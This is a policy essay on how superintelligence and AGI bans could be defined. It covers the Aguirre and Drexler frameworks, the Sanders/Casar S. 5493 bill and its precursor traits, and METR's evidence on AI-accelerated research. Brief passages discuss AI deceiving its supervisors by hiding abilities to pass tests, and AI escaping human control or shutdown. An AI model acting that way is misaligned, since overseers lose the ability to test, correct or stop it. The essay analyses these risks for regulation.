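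Testing what models can do is the main alternative to counting FLOP. *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, reduces 14 cognitive abilities to four domains to save developers work: attention and search, comprehension and expression, learning and abstraction, and quantitative and logical reasoning. A developer would test a model against human performance in each domain and average the results into a single measure of generality. Burden and colleagues deliberately set no pass mark, and the result depends on the kind of average, as it did for superintelligence. They also found that a model's generality depends partly on the software around it, which a test of the model alone would miss.

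A developer can estimate compute before training starts, which is an advantage over tests. Regulators could use compute to decide which models need a closer look and tests to settle the exceptions. The European Commission has left room for this by saying it may consider test results in future.

### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

Generality is only part of what worries people about superintelligence. A model that gives mediocre answers on every subject, and only when asked, is general but not very threatening. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre therefore judges systems by three properties together: autonomy (how far a system acts without human input or oversight), generality (the breadth of what it can do), and intelligence (how competently it does it). He reads AGI as "Autonomous-General-Intelligence" and thinks the danger lies where all three properties are high, a combination he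 says only humans currently have.

Most existing AI systems are strong in one or two of three properties: intelligence, generality and autonomy. Stockfish is extremely competent, but only at chess. A self-driving car acts on its own, but only on the road. A chatbot that waits for questions is very general and quite intelligent but has little autonomy.

Aguirre's rules tighten as more of the properties are present:

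- A system weak in all three would face no special requirements.
- Developers could freely train a system that is strong in one, but depending on its risks and uses they might need approval to release it.
- With two strong properties, the developer would have to register the training with a national authority. Before release it would also need independent audits and a safety case, which is a documented argument that the risk of major harm is acceptably low.
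- With all three, the authority would have to approve a safety and security plan before training began, and the developer would have to guarantee before release that people could control the system and shut it down.

A separate cap on computing power would prohibit the largest systems. Aguirre would also impose strict liability on developers of systems that combine all three properties, making them pay for harm even if they took every reasonable precaution. Developers of more limited systems would get a safe harbour from this liability, which would give developers a commercial reason to leave out one of the properties.

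This approach treats narrowness as one way to make AI safer, alongside keeping a person in charge and limiting the system's abilities. It also helps interpret the word "tools" in the 2025 statement. Aguirre's definition of tool AI includes both narrow AI and general-purpose AI that is about as capable as a typical person. But the definition also requires guaranteed control, and he writes that general-purpose models, as developers now make them, are unpredictable even in principle. An ordinary chatbot therefore meets the definition's ability requirement but lacks the guaranteed control.

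All three properties are matters of degree, as Aguirre acknowledges, so a regulator would have to decide how much of each counts as strong. The scheme also weights autonomy heavily, though it is the easiest property to change after release. A highly intelligent, general system that only answers questions has two strong properties and would escape the strictest tier, even though a terrorist could act on its answers. Still, the scheme handles mixed cases better than a single line between narrow and general, because a system can move up one tier without going straight from lawful to forbidden.

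### A general model that does specialist work

Protein design used to be a task for specialised models. OpenAI's *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences* describes one it made in 2025, GPT-4b micro. OpenAI started with a scaled-down version of the general-purpose GPT-4o and trained it further, mostly on protein sequences. The specialised model therefore came from a general one, but it was still a separate model with a separate job.

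General models have since begun to do the work of narrow biological tools, and can rebuild some of those tools. SecureBio, a group that tests AI models for biological risks, found in its summer 2026 *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* that this general-purpose OpenAI model was excellent at carrying out protein-design workflows and at reproducing published biological AI tools.

GPT-5.6 Sol is still easy to classify as general-purpose, even when it is designing a protein. But systems cannot be sorted by the work they do, because a law that exempted "AI for protein design" would exempt GPT-5.6 Sol along with the specialist models. The exemption would have to cover only models that can do little else, and no further rule would be needed.

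SecureBio's finding is more relevant to the promise that specialised tools alone could give society the medical benefits of AI. If general models came to design much better proteins than specialised tools can, restricting general models would mean giving up more of those benefits. A general model's skill at carrying out design workflows is not evidence that this has happened, since the workflows may still depend on specialised tools.

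### Many narrow systems joined together

The opposite problem is general ability made out of narrow parts, which Drexler calls comprehensive AI services. LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines a service as a system that delivers a bounded result for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. Examples include translating a letter and designing a gearbox. No single service has to be general or pursue an open-ended goal.

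Drexler sketches how software could join separate AI services. A central program converts each request into an embedding, a long list of numbers, so that similar requests get similar lists. Each service has its own list, and the program passes the request to the services whose lists most closely match the request's list. This would work on a very large scale. Drexler cites an algorithm that found the 100 closest matches among more than ten million lists within milliseconds on a single processor.

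If no service matches well, the request goes to another service that trains new ones. If that fails too, a broader and more expensive service does the research needed to fill the gap. Drexler concludes that a collection that can extend itself this way is already general AI. It differs from the usual picture of AGI mainly in that no single agent is in charge.

In Drexler's account, AI improves because services automate more and more of AI research, while no system modifies itself. An inspector who examined the services one at a time would find only narrow systems. A law against recursive self-improvement could fail in the same way, because it would never apply if it were aimed at a machine that rewrites its own code.

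In *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, a review of his own report after four years, Drexler wrote that he had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services. Instead, a single general model could translate, summarise, answer medical questions and write code, and companies adapted it to particular jobs. He still thought it safer to divide work among task-focused systems than to build one powerful agent, and he noted that practical applications increasingly combined several models.

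A comprehensive set of AI services can do far more than any single service in it, so the difference between narrow and general remains. A restriction would need a rule that treats services working together as one system, much like the rule needed for 50,000 copies of a lawful AGI. The rule is fairly simple to apply when one company runs all the services. When the services belong to different companies and a customer's own software connects them, it makes sense to apply it to whoever operates the program that assigns the tasks, because the services remain separate without that program.

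People disagree about whether the combined system should be banned. Drexler expects such services to reach superintelligent performance while people keep control of what they do. A ban based on ability would cover them as soon as they outperformed all humans at essentially all tasks. Aguirre's test would be more lenient if people kept the system's autonomy low. The choice between the two depends on whether the danger comes from ability itself or from ability combined with autonomy.

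### Tools that become agents

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made an influential case for keeping advanced AI as a tool in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*, a 2012 critique of the organisation now called MIRI. His example was Google Maps, which works out a good route and displays it, but the driver can ignore it. An agent would work out the best action the same way but then take it. Karnofsky thought that even a very capable AI could work like the map. It would report which action would best serve a goal, what would probably follow and what the alternatives were, and a person would decide. He pointed out that software normally works this way, and criticised the institute for neglecting the possibility when it warned about AGI.

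The essayist Gwern Branwen replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that tools would lose out to agents. His argument is partly economic. A person who has to approve every step is slow and expensive, so a company that lets its system act on its own will tend to beat one that doesn't. He also argued that agents would be more intelligent, because a system that can choose which data to collect, which experiments to run and how long to work on a problem will learn more than one limited to what people give it. If he is right, keeping AI as a tool makes it less capable as well as slower.

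Google's data centres are a small example of the economic pressure. In 2016 a DeepMind system recommended settings for the cooling equipment, and staff decided whether to apply them. Staff found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort, so by 2018 the system was adjusting the equipment directly, within limits they set.

Drexler argued in 2019 that AI services could do anything useful that a general agent could. He accepted that competition would push people to hand fast, tactical decisions over to AI, but thought the pressure much weaker for strategic decisions, where speed matters less and people can evaluate advice before acting on it. This is plausible for a government considering a war, but less so for an investor who wants an AI to make money without supervision. Four years later, in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, he wrote that language models had made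 general agents look easier to build than he had thought, and that somebody would probably build them.

Companies now sell general-purpose AI models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes one that fills in online forms, updates customer records, and installs and tests software. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of how well AI can operate a computer, the model scored 72.6% and took roughly 40 minutes per task. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes.

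Small gains in accuracy can turn a tool into an agent, because errors build up over a long task. *Keep the Future Human* gives the arithmetic for a job in which 20 steps must all go right. A model that gets each step right 97% of the time will finish the job only about half the time (0.97^20 ≈ 0.54). At 99.5% per step, it will finish about nine times out of ten. A developer who only wanted a more accurate chatbot would also have made a much better agent.

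Branwen has the stronger argument about what companies will build, but the distinction between narrow and general AI still holds, because the cooling system became an agent without becoming any more general. His argument does rule out classifying a model as a tool only once, on release, because a customer can connect the same model to a web browser and a bank account the next morning. A further rule would have to limit which accounts and tools people may connect to a model, how long it may run unattended and which actions need a person's approval. It would have to apply to the companies that deploy models as well as those that train them.

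### A narrow system that is dangerous in itself

Narrow AI can be dangerous without becoming any broader. In *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* (2022), Fabio Urbina and colleagues describe an experiment at a small American drug company with a program that could only design molecules. The program was used to design medicines and normally avoided toxic molecules, but for the experiment they made it favour them. In less than six hours it generated 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX and other known chemical weapons. They did not make any of them, and a design is a long way from a usable weapon.

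Biological design tools, which propose new proteins or stretches of DNA, raise a similar worry, and some biological agents can also spread from person to person. Such a tool would not be a superintelligence under any of the usual definitions. Even the MIRI treaty's definition requires a system that could both plan and carry out humanity's destruction. Aguirre's scheme partly addresses this by letting regulators require approval before the release of a system that is strong in only one property.

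This problem does not invalidate the distinction either, but a narrow system is not necessarily safe. A restriction on superintelligence would need to be accompanied by separate rules for particular dangers, such as limits on who can use a design tool or a requirement that DNA manufacturers check what their customers order.

EU law already has a rule of this kind for a different harm. Mayer Brown explains that a 2026 amendment to the AI Act bans AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, and that providers had until 2 December 2026 to comply. The ban covers apps built for this purpose, which may be extremely narrow, and any system that a company sells without reasonable measures to prevent such images, which can include a general-purpose image generator.

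Rules on biological risk also need to cover both general-purpose models and specialised design tools. When SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol with OpenAI's biological-risk filters switched off, a version close to the released model scored higher on three of SecureBio's four knowledge benchmarks than any model it had previously tested. A rule limited to design tools would not apply to GPT-5.6 Sol, but one based on the dangerous ability would cover both.

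## What would the bills in Congress and Parliament prohibit?

Some legislators have proposed banning AI systems with dangerous abilities as well as superintelligence. On 23 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, numbered S. 5493 in the Senate. It would permanently ban superintelligence in the United States, along with any AI system with at least one of six listed traits. It would also pause work on other advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was ready to regulate it. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill with similar aims in the UK Parliament the same month. A 2025 bill by the Republican senator Josh Hawley also defines superintelligence, but it would only require the government to test for it.

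### Two versions of the definition

Sanders and Casar announced their bill on 3 September and changed its definition of superintelligence before introducing it. Their first summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance. The introduced bill covers AI that exceeds human performance, according to both Stan's *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (2026) and the Associated Press report in Fortune, *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). Both versions also contain a second test, based on what a system could do to humanity, and a system that meets either test counts as a superintelligence.

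| | Summary of 3 September | Bill introduced on 23 September |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with people | Matches or exceeds them | Exceeds them |
| Range of abilities | "A broad range of domains or tasks" | Most domains or tasks |
| Second test | Could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government | Could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity |

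The first version would have banned AGI, which matches people across the full range of cognitive tasks. It would also have banned many weaker systems, because a range of tasks can be broad without including most of what people do. It might have applied to OpenAI's Astra model, which was released on the day of the announcement. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said Astra could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI.

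Under the introduced version, an AI that only equalled people would not meet the first test. But this change would exclude few real systems, because an AI could meet the test by outperforming people only slightly. A program that was as accurate as a human accountant but finished the accounts in a minute would arguably already exceed the accountant's performance. The October 2025 statement, by contrast, refers to systems that could "significantly outperform all humans".

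A bill's scope also depends on which people a court would compare an AI system with. Stan and the Associated Press describe the standard as human performance or ability, without mentioning experts. Beating an average adult at most tasks is far easier than beating all humans at essentially all tasks.

S. 5493 would ban the hypothetical model that beats the best experts in seven of ten domains but falls short of an average adult in the other three, if "most" means more than half and a court counts the same ten domains. The 2025 statement would not cover that model.

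The September summary also covered any system that "can easily be modified" to have the necessary abilities. Such a phrase would stop a developer from keeping a model legal by leaving it bad at something trivial. It would also cover a model whose developer had trained it not to use a dangerous ability, if a customer could easily undo that training. It would most restrict companies that publish their models' weights, because anyone can download and retrain those models.

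The second test resembles the definition in the MIRI treaty, which covers AI that could plan and carry out humanity's destruction. Disempowerment is broader, since people could survive and still permanently lose control of their affairs. The first summary also mentioned "undermining the U.S. government", which would have broadened the test much further. A hacking campaign or a flood of forged documents can undermine a government, and neither requires an AI smarter than people. The Associated Press and Stan mention only humanity in their accounts of the test as introduced. Like the treaty's definition, the test depends on an ability that nobody can safely try out.

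### The precursor characteristics

The bill's list of "superintelligence precursor characteristics" extends the ban much further than either test. A critical article in the libertarian magazine Reason, *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), quotes the general definition, which is any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The six that the bill lists include the capacity to:

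- automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development
- get around restrictions in order to hack into computers
- "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, meaning help people design them better or faster than they otherwise could
- deceive humans
- modify its own functions.

Reason describes the first two, and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes the other three. Reason and Roll Call both report that the bill would ban systems with a precursor characteristic, whereas Stan calls a system's ability to change its own functions a warning sign to watch for.

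Automating AI research has the clearest connection with superintelligence, because an AI that can do it could start the intelligence explosion that Good predicted. But the wording doesn't specify how much automation is enough. AI research includes reading papers, choosing a question, writing code, running experiments and interpreting the results, and a system might do one of these steps without help, or all of them. "Greatly accelerate" is also vague, since it could mean twice as fast or ten times as fast. Reason points out that "automate" has no adverb like "greatly" to limit it, and argues that existing models already qualify.

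The bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and does not define it. Reason treats this as a flaw. But basing the rule on the capacity to automate research has the advantage that the rule could also cover a collection of services like Drexler's, in which no program rewrites itself, if a court treated the services as one system.

Helping with weapons design is dangerous whether or not it leads to superintelligence. The drug-design program that proposed the nerve agent VX in the 2022 experiment could only design molecules. If the ban applies to any AI system with a listed trait, as Reason describes it, owning such a program could be a crime under a law about superintelligence. Its owner could argue that a molecule designer could never lead to superintelligence and so has no precursor characteristic, but a prosecutor would answer that Congress had settled the point by listing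 weapons design.

The ability to deceive humans is even more widespread. Pluribus, a poker program that researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Facebook presented in 2019, beat professional players partly by bluffing. A chatbot can write a convincing lie for a character in a novel. Deception matters for safety when it targets the people who supervise a system, because an AI that can hide its abilities might pass the tests meant to detect them. A clause covering only deception of developers, testers and regulators would address that danger without restricting poker programs.

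### Forbidden acts and penalties

The 2025 statement calls for a prohibition on "development". S. 5493 is broader and would prohibit anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with a precursor characteristic. Reason notes that deployment includes use inside a company, so a company couldn't escape the ban by keeping a model off the market and using it only to help build the next one.

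The ban on possession would apply even to a model that nobody is running. A laboratory would have to delete its stored weights for any model with one of the traits, and so would a hobbyist who had downloaded a published one. The ban could also stop safety researchers from studying the systems that worry them most, since studying a model closely usually requires having a copy. Sanders and Casar mention no exemption for safety research in their September summary. But they would have the new agency monitor frontier systems at every stage and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so at least some people would have to be allowed to handle such systems.

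The ban on funding would apply to investors and charitable foundations as well as AI companies. Someone who invests in a company with many products may not know which of its models can automate research. That investor's legal risk would depend on the state of mind a prosecutor has to prove.

According to Reason, the criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. In American criminal law, recklessness usually means consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk. This partly solves the problem that developers can't be sure what a model can do until they have trained it. A prosecutor would only have to prove that executives knew of a serious risk that the model would be able to hack into computers and went ahead, even if they didn't know that it would.

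But frontier developers expect each model to be better at programming and research than the last, so they would run that risk with almost every new model. An executive's best defence might be evidence that the company had tested the model repeatedly during training and was ready to stop. Recklessness would be harder to prove against an ordinary investor, who is much less likely to know about a model's abilities.

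Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years. In its announcement, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders compared this with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The announcement also said that companies could face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means being forced to dissolve, and that both penalties would apply to attempts to get around the rules. The Associated Press reported that the 20-year maximum in the introduced bill would apply in some cases.

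### The pause and the charter

A separate part of the bill would pause work on advanced AI systems, which it defines as those trained with 10^25 or more operations. The pause would begin as soon as the law took effect. Because it applies to a class of systems rather than only to new training runs, it would probably also stop companies from refining models they had already trained, which a ban on pre-training alone would allow. Customers could presumably keep using an existing advanced model during the pause, unless it had a precursor characteristic.

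Stan reports that the pause would end once the new department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. The bill replaces the statement's conditions (scientific consensus and public support) with administrative ones, which are easier to verify but also easier for politicians to influence. A president who disliked the pause could shorten it by filling the posts quickly and issuing lenient rules, while a Senate that liked it could prolong it by refusing to confirm the department's leaders.

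Nobody can predict how long the pause would last. Congress created the Department of Homeland Security in November 2002 and it opened the following March, but it mostly combined 22 existing agencies. A Department of Artificial Intelligence would have to recruit many of its specialists from the industry it regulated.

The ban on superintelligence in S. 5493 is permanent, so it would remain after the pause. The prohibition proposed in the statement would last at least until its two conditions were met. Under the bill, Congress would have to change the law to lift the ban, even if superintelligence were proven safe.

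Stan explains that after the pause, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI, much as an American bank needs one to open. Roll Call reports that they would also have to submit plans before developing a system and get final approval before releasing it to the public. The computing power used in training determines which systems this licensing scheme covers.

A charter requirement for sellers could apply to companies that don't train any models. A company that builds a fractions tutor on another company's advanced model is also, in a sense, selling access to that model. If the department required a charter for that, a rule about the largest models would apply to thousands of small software companies. Those companies would be unaffected if only the company that trained the model needed a charter.

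### Why the ban starts below superintelligence

The sponsors include precursors because they think a ban on finished superintelligences alone would come too late. Narativ quotes Casar telling reporters that development had to stop before there were "machines that go beyond humans' ability to shut them down". A court order to switch off such a machine would be useless. According to the September summary, the new agency would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, but by Casar's reasoning that might work only if the system had not yet been switched on or was still under control.

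How far below superintelligence a ban needs to start depends on how quickly a precursor could lead to it. If AI that automates research could produce a superintelligence within weeks, regulators might have no chance to act first, and banning the precursor would be the only reliable way to prevent the superintelligence. If it took ten years, they could inspect each new model and stop development later, when the danger was clearer. People could then keep using many systems that the bill would ban.

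Some evidence suggests that AI has sped up AI research. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. The estimate is for well-specified tasks, so progress on less clearly defined work may be slower. Doubling the pace of progress also falls far short of an intelligence explosion. The estimate is a reason to watch research automation closely, but it doesn't settle whether a ban has to begin there.

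According to Reason, Casar posted "Ban RSI" (recursive self-improvement) a day after METR published the estimate. He later told the podcast *Machine Gods* that a "skinny bill" against it would be a priority in the next Congress and might attract Republican support. Such a bill could leave out weapons design and deception and focus on recursive self-improvement, the precursor most clearly connected to superintelligence. But when asked on the podcast how the ban would work, Casar pointed to S. 5493, so a narrower bill would still need a better standard for how much automation is too much.

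S. 5493's ban on precursors would also cover AGI, because an AGI could by definition do the work of an AI researcher and therefore automate AI research. The sponsors changed "match or exceed" to "exceed", so the introduced bill no longer counts AI that only matches people as a superintelligence. That change makes less difference than it seems to, since AGI would still be banned as a precursor. To leave AGI lawful, Congress would also have to narrow the research clause, perhaps by banning the use of AI to automate AI research instead of banning every system that could do it.

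### What the sponsors say they would spare

When Sanders and Casar presented the bill to reporters, Casar was enthusiastic about the medical breakthroughs that AI might bring and said the bill would not pause all AI systems. He was right, because the pause applies only to systems trained with at least 10^25 operations. Developers could continue working on smaller systems, such as a speech transcriber or a modest chatbot.

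His assurance doesn't extend to the ban on precursors, which depends on what a system can do. Reason and Roll Call mention no minimum amount of training compute for the ban. A small model that was good at finding ways into computers could therefore be allowed under the pause but illegal under the ban. Companies developing medical AI would have more certainty if the bill expressly exempted narrow systems, or at least medical uses that don't involve a listed trait. The September summary includes neither exemption.

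Sanders described the target more narrowly than the bill does. He asked the Associated Press whether people really wanted to develop a superintelligence that, once smarter than human beings, "could act independently of human control". He was combining ability with autonomy, much as Aguirre does. The bill's first test requires only ability, so it would cover a system that outperformed people at most tasks but acted only when asked.

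### Prospects in Congress

The bill is very unlikely to become law in its present form. The Associated Press gave it long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress that has struggled to agree even on milder rules for AI. If the bill has not passed when the 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse, and Sanders and Casar would have to introduce it again.

The day before the sponsors introduced the bill, President Trump said at the United Nations, "Whoever wins superintelligence wins". Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, objected to a compulsory pause at home without an international agreement. The bill would require the new department to work with the State Department towards agreements banning superintelligence, but the American pause would not depend on them. The September summary also mentions export controls as a way to prevent the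 development of superintelligence abroad.

Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who said he was speaking for himself. The Alliance for Secure AI worries about superintelligence too, but its head, Brendan Steinhauser, credited the sponsors with taking the subject seriously and called for "a more measured approach".

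### The British bill

Sobel's Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill came from ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against the risk of extinction from superintelligence. ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* describes a draft that would prohibit the development of superintelligent AI in the UK. The parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg helped write it. The draft would also "monitor and restrict" precursors, which is milder than the American bill's ban. A restriction could require registration or prior permission, or limit who may use a system. A company could then keep a model that speeds up AI research, under supervision, instead of having to destroy it.

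The bill would also have the UK begin leading negotiations on an international agreement. ControlAI regards the domestic ban as a first step towards one. A British ban would affect Google DeepMind, which is based in London, but a company with laboratories in several countries could move its most advanced work abroad. Britain would then lose jobs without making superintelligence less likely. The ban might still help in negotiations, because Britain could ask other countries to accept a rule it had already accepted.

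*The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) links the British and American bills to growing fears that powerful AI systems will escape human control. Both bills have a poor chance of becoming law. Sobel's is a private member's bill, which means it comes from an individual MP and not from the government. Such bills very rarely become law because Parliament gives them so little time, according to *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* by the law firm Pinsent Masons. They normally get 13 Fridays a session in the House of Commons, and opponents can keep talking until the time runs out. Some important laws began this way, including the Abortion Act of 1967, but that one passed because the government found extra time for it. Without similar help, Sobel's bill is mainly a way to get Parliament to consider a ban.

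### Hawley's testing bill

Hawley introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, or S. 2938, in September 2025. It would have the Department of Energy test advanced AI systems, which the bill defines as those trained with more than 10^26 operations. The tests would include assessments by outside organisations and attempts to get past a model's safeguards using methods at least as strong as those people use in the real world. A company that released an advanced AI system without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*.

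The program would also have to assess the prospect of superintelligence. Hawley's definition has three parts, and a system must meet all of them or be easy to modify so that it does:

- It can work autonomously and effectively for long periods, in open-ended settings and towards broad goals.
- It can match or exceed human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks.
- It could potentially modify or improve its own functions in ways that might plausibly get around human control.

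Hawley's second condition is very close to the wording in Sanders and Casar's first summary a year later. It would include AGI, but that does little harm in a testing bill, because a company whose model met the definition by mistake would get a closer inspection. Under a ban, the company could lose the model and its executives could go to prison. Sanders and Casar therefore needed a more precise definition than Hawley did, but their first summary used a looser one, with "a broad range" in place of "most" and no requirement of autonomy.

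Testing first would also show officials how models perform on tasks related to autonomy and self-modification, which Congress would need to know before setting a limit for a ban. But Hawley's bill controls release, so a company could develop a dangerous model and use it internally before submitting it for testing. The bill would have officials draw up plans for extreme cases, covering containment and possible nationalisation, but these plans would not forbid the system. The Senate referred S. 2938 to its Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. Like S. 5493, it will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

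### Rules that need no definition

A licensing law could avoid defining superintelligence. The charter requirement in S. 5493 would do this if Congress passed it without the ban, because companies would need permission for any system above a given amount of training compute. A California bill from December 2026, SB 27, avoids the definition without issuing licences. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who support the bill and advised one of its sponsoring organisations, explain in *Analyzing SB 27* that it would apply to developers that had spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the past year and had trained at least one model with more than 10^25 FLOP. From April 2027, those developers could devote only a set percentage of their computing power to such research. They would also have to wait for a set period after last changing a model's weights before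 using the model to automate that research. During the wait they could still sell the public access to the model, whereas S. 5493 would ban the same model because it can automate AI research.

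## Would today's leading models already be banned?

S. 5493 would make a frontier model of late 2026 illegal if it exceeded human performance across most domains or tasks, could destroy or disempower humanity, or had any one of the precursor traits. The leading models don't clearly meet either definition of superintelligence, but they probably have several of the traits.

### Most domains or tasks

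Even the best models still get some very easy questions wrong. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer without special knowledge. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. Faisal (2026) explains in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that the questions form 136 families of four. Each family has one original question and three variants with different wording, objects or layout.

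On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly. When Kelly and colleagues required consistently correct answers across repeated tries and close variants, the same five averaged 85.8%, with GPT-6.2 Astra highest at 92.4%. Mistakes in visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers, and letting a model reason for longer helped far less with pictures than with text.

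The exam exaggerates how often models fail at easy tasks in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 got it wrong at least once in four tries. Repeating each question also explains part of the drop from 97% to 86%. A model that is right 97% of the time and makes its mistakes at random will get four answers in a row right only about 89% of the time (0.97^4 ≈ 0.89). People also make occasional mistakes on easy tasks such as counting mugs.

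AI has produced a computer-checked proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a stronger form of the most famous problem about prime numbers. A model that can prove this but misreads a neon sign falls outside the October 2025 statement. It could still meet the bill's "most domains" test, even if it failed the whole domain of interpreting pictures.

A company would have a better defence in the word "exceeds". People already score close to 100% on easy tasks, so a model can match their accuracy but can barely exceed it. Much of a working day consists of such tasks, like reading a label or finding the right file. If a court counted tasks one by one and considered only accuracy, not speed, even a model that is brilliant at mathematics might not exceed human performance at most of them.

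Whether today's leading models would be banned also depends on which people they are compared with. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six leading models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. An average adult with no training in that work probably wouldn't meet it either.

Axios reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested GPT-6 Astra could qualify as AGI, which could matter legally. An AGI in the usual sense would not meet the introduced bill's first test, but the definition in OpenAI's charter, outperforming humans at most economically valuable work, comes close to it. If Brockman had that definition in mind, a prosecutor alleging recklessness could quote him as evidence that OpenAI knew of the risk. However, he said only that Astra "could" qualify, and his praise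 for his company's new product is not a measurement of its abilities.

There is less evidence that current models meet the bill's other definition, the ability to plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's models as of 15 July were low. This is only indirect evidence about what the models could do, because the judgement concerned automated research and good safeguards can keep the risk from a capable model low.

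### Faster AI research

The first precursor trait is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Either capacity is enough, and the best evidence that models accelerate research is much stronger than the evidence that they automate it.

METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, after its staff spent eleven weeks at the company between August and October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they relied on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other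 analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

Including models from all developers brought the estimate down to 1.4. METR said this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it.

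Outsiders can't check that guess. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. The public models alone are weaker evidence of acceleration. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that someone looking only at them could see a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. The acceleration becomes clear once the chart includes models Anthropic has kept for internal use.

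Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the pace of progress would take much more than doubling researchers' output. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. Models improve through bigger training runs and better methods. Suppose each used to contribute one point of progress a year, for a total of two. If training runs grow no faster than before, better methods must contribute three points instead of one to bring the total to four.

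Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra uses a simple economic model in which the two matter equally:

rate of discovery ∝ √(labour × computing power for experiments)

If the computing power stays the same, tripling the rate of discovery takes nine times as much labour. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra puts the necessary increase at four to nine times, and then raises it to about ten because researchers who work faster also use up the easy ideas faster. The same arithmetic, without that last adjustment, gives very different results for METR's different estimates:

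| METR's estimate | Overall pace | Pace of better methods | Researchers' labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest alternative analysis | 1.1 times | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |
| All developers' models included | 1.4 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| Main estimate | 1.9 times | 2.8 times | 7.8 times |
| Highest alternative analysis | 2.9 times | 4.8 times | 23 times |

These figures assume that AI caused all of the acceleration, so they somewhat overstate its contribution. Anthropic's staff informally report a roughly twelvefold speed-up. But METR (2026) had concluded in May that an earlier staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such questions.

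Whether 1.9 times counts as "greatly" is debatable, but Anthropic has made it harder for itself to argue that it doesn't. Its safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", which requires progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. Benzinga (2026) reported that in August Anthropic did not think its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. By November, Anthropic stated in a filing for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks it already has. If Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, it could hardly tell a court that AI had not greatly accelerated its research. Google has more room to argue, because its model card for Gemini 4 Argon lists its own thresholds for automating and accelerating AI research as not reached, as FutureSearch notes.

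A prosecutor would still have to link the acceleration to a particular system, because the bill bans systems and METR measured the acceleration at a company. That link would probably be easiest to show for an internal model. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* describes an unreleased "Model 2" that scored 62.8% on a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, versus 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. The bill's ban on internal use could apply to Model 2.

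### Research without people

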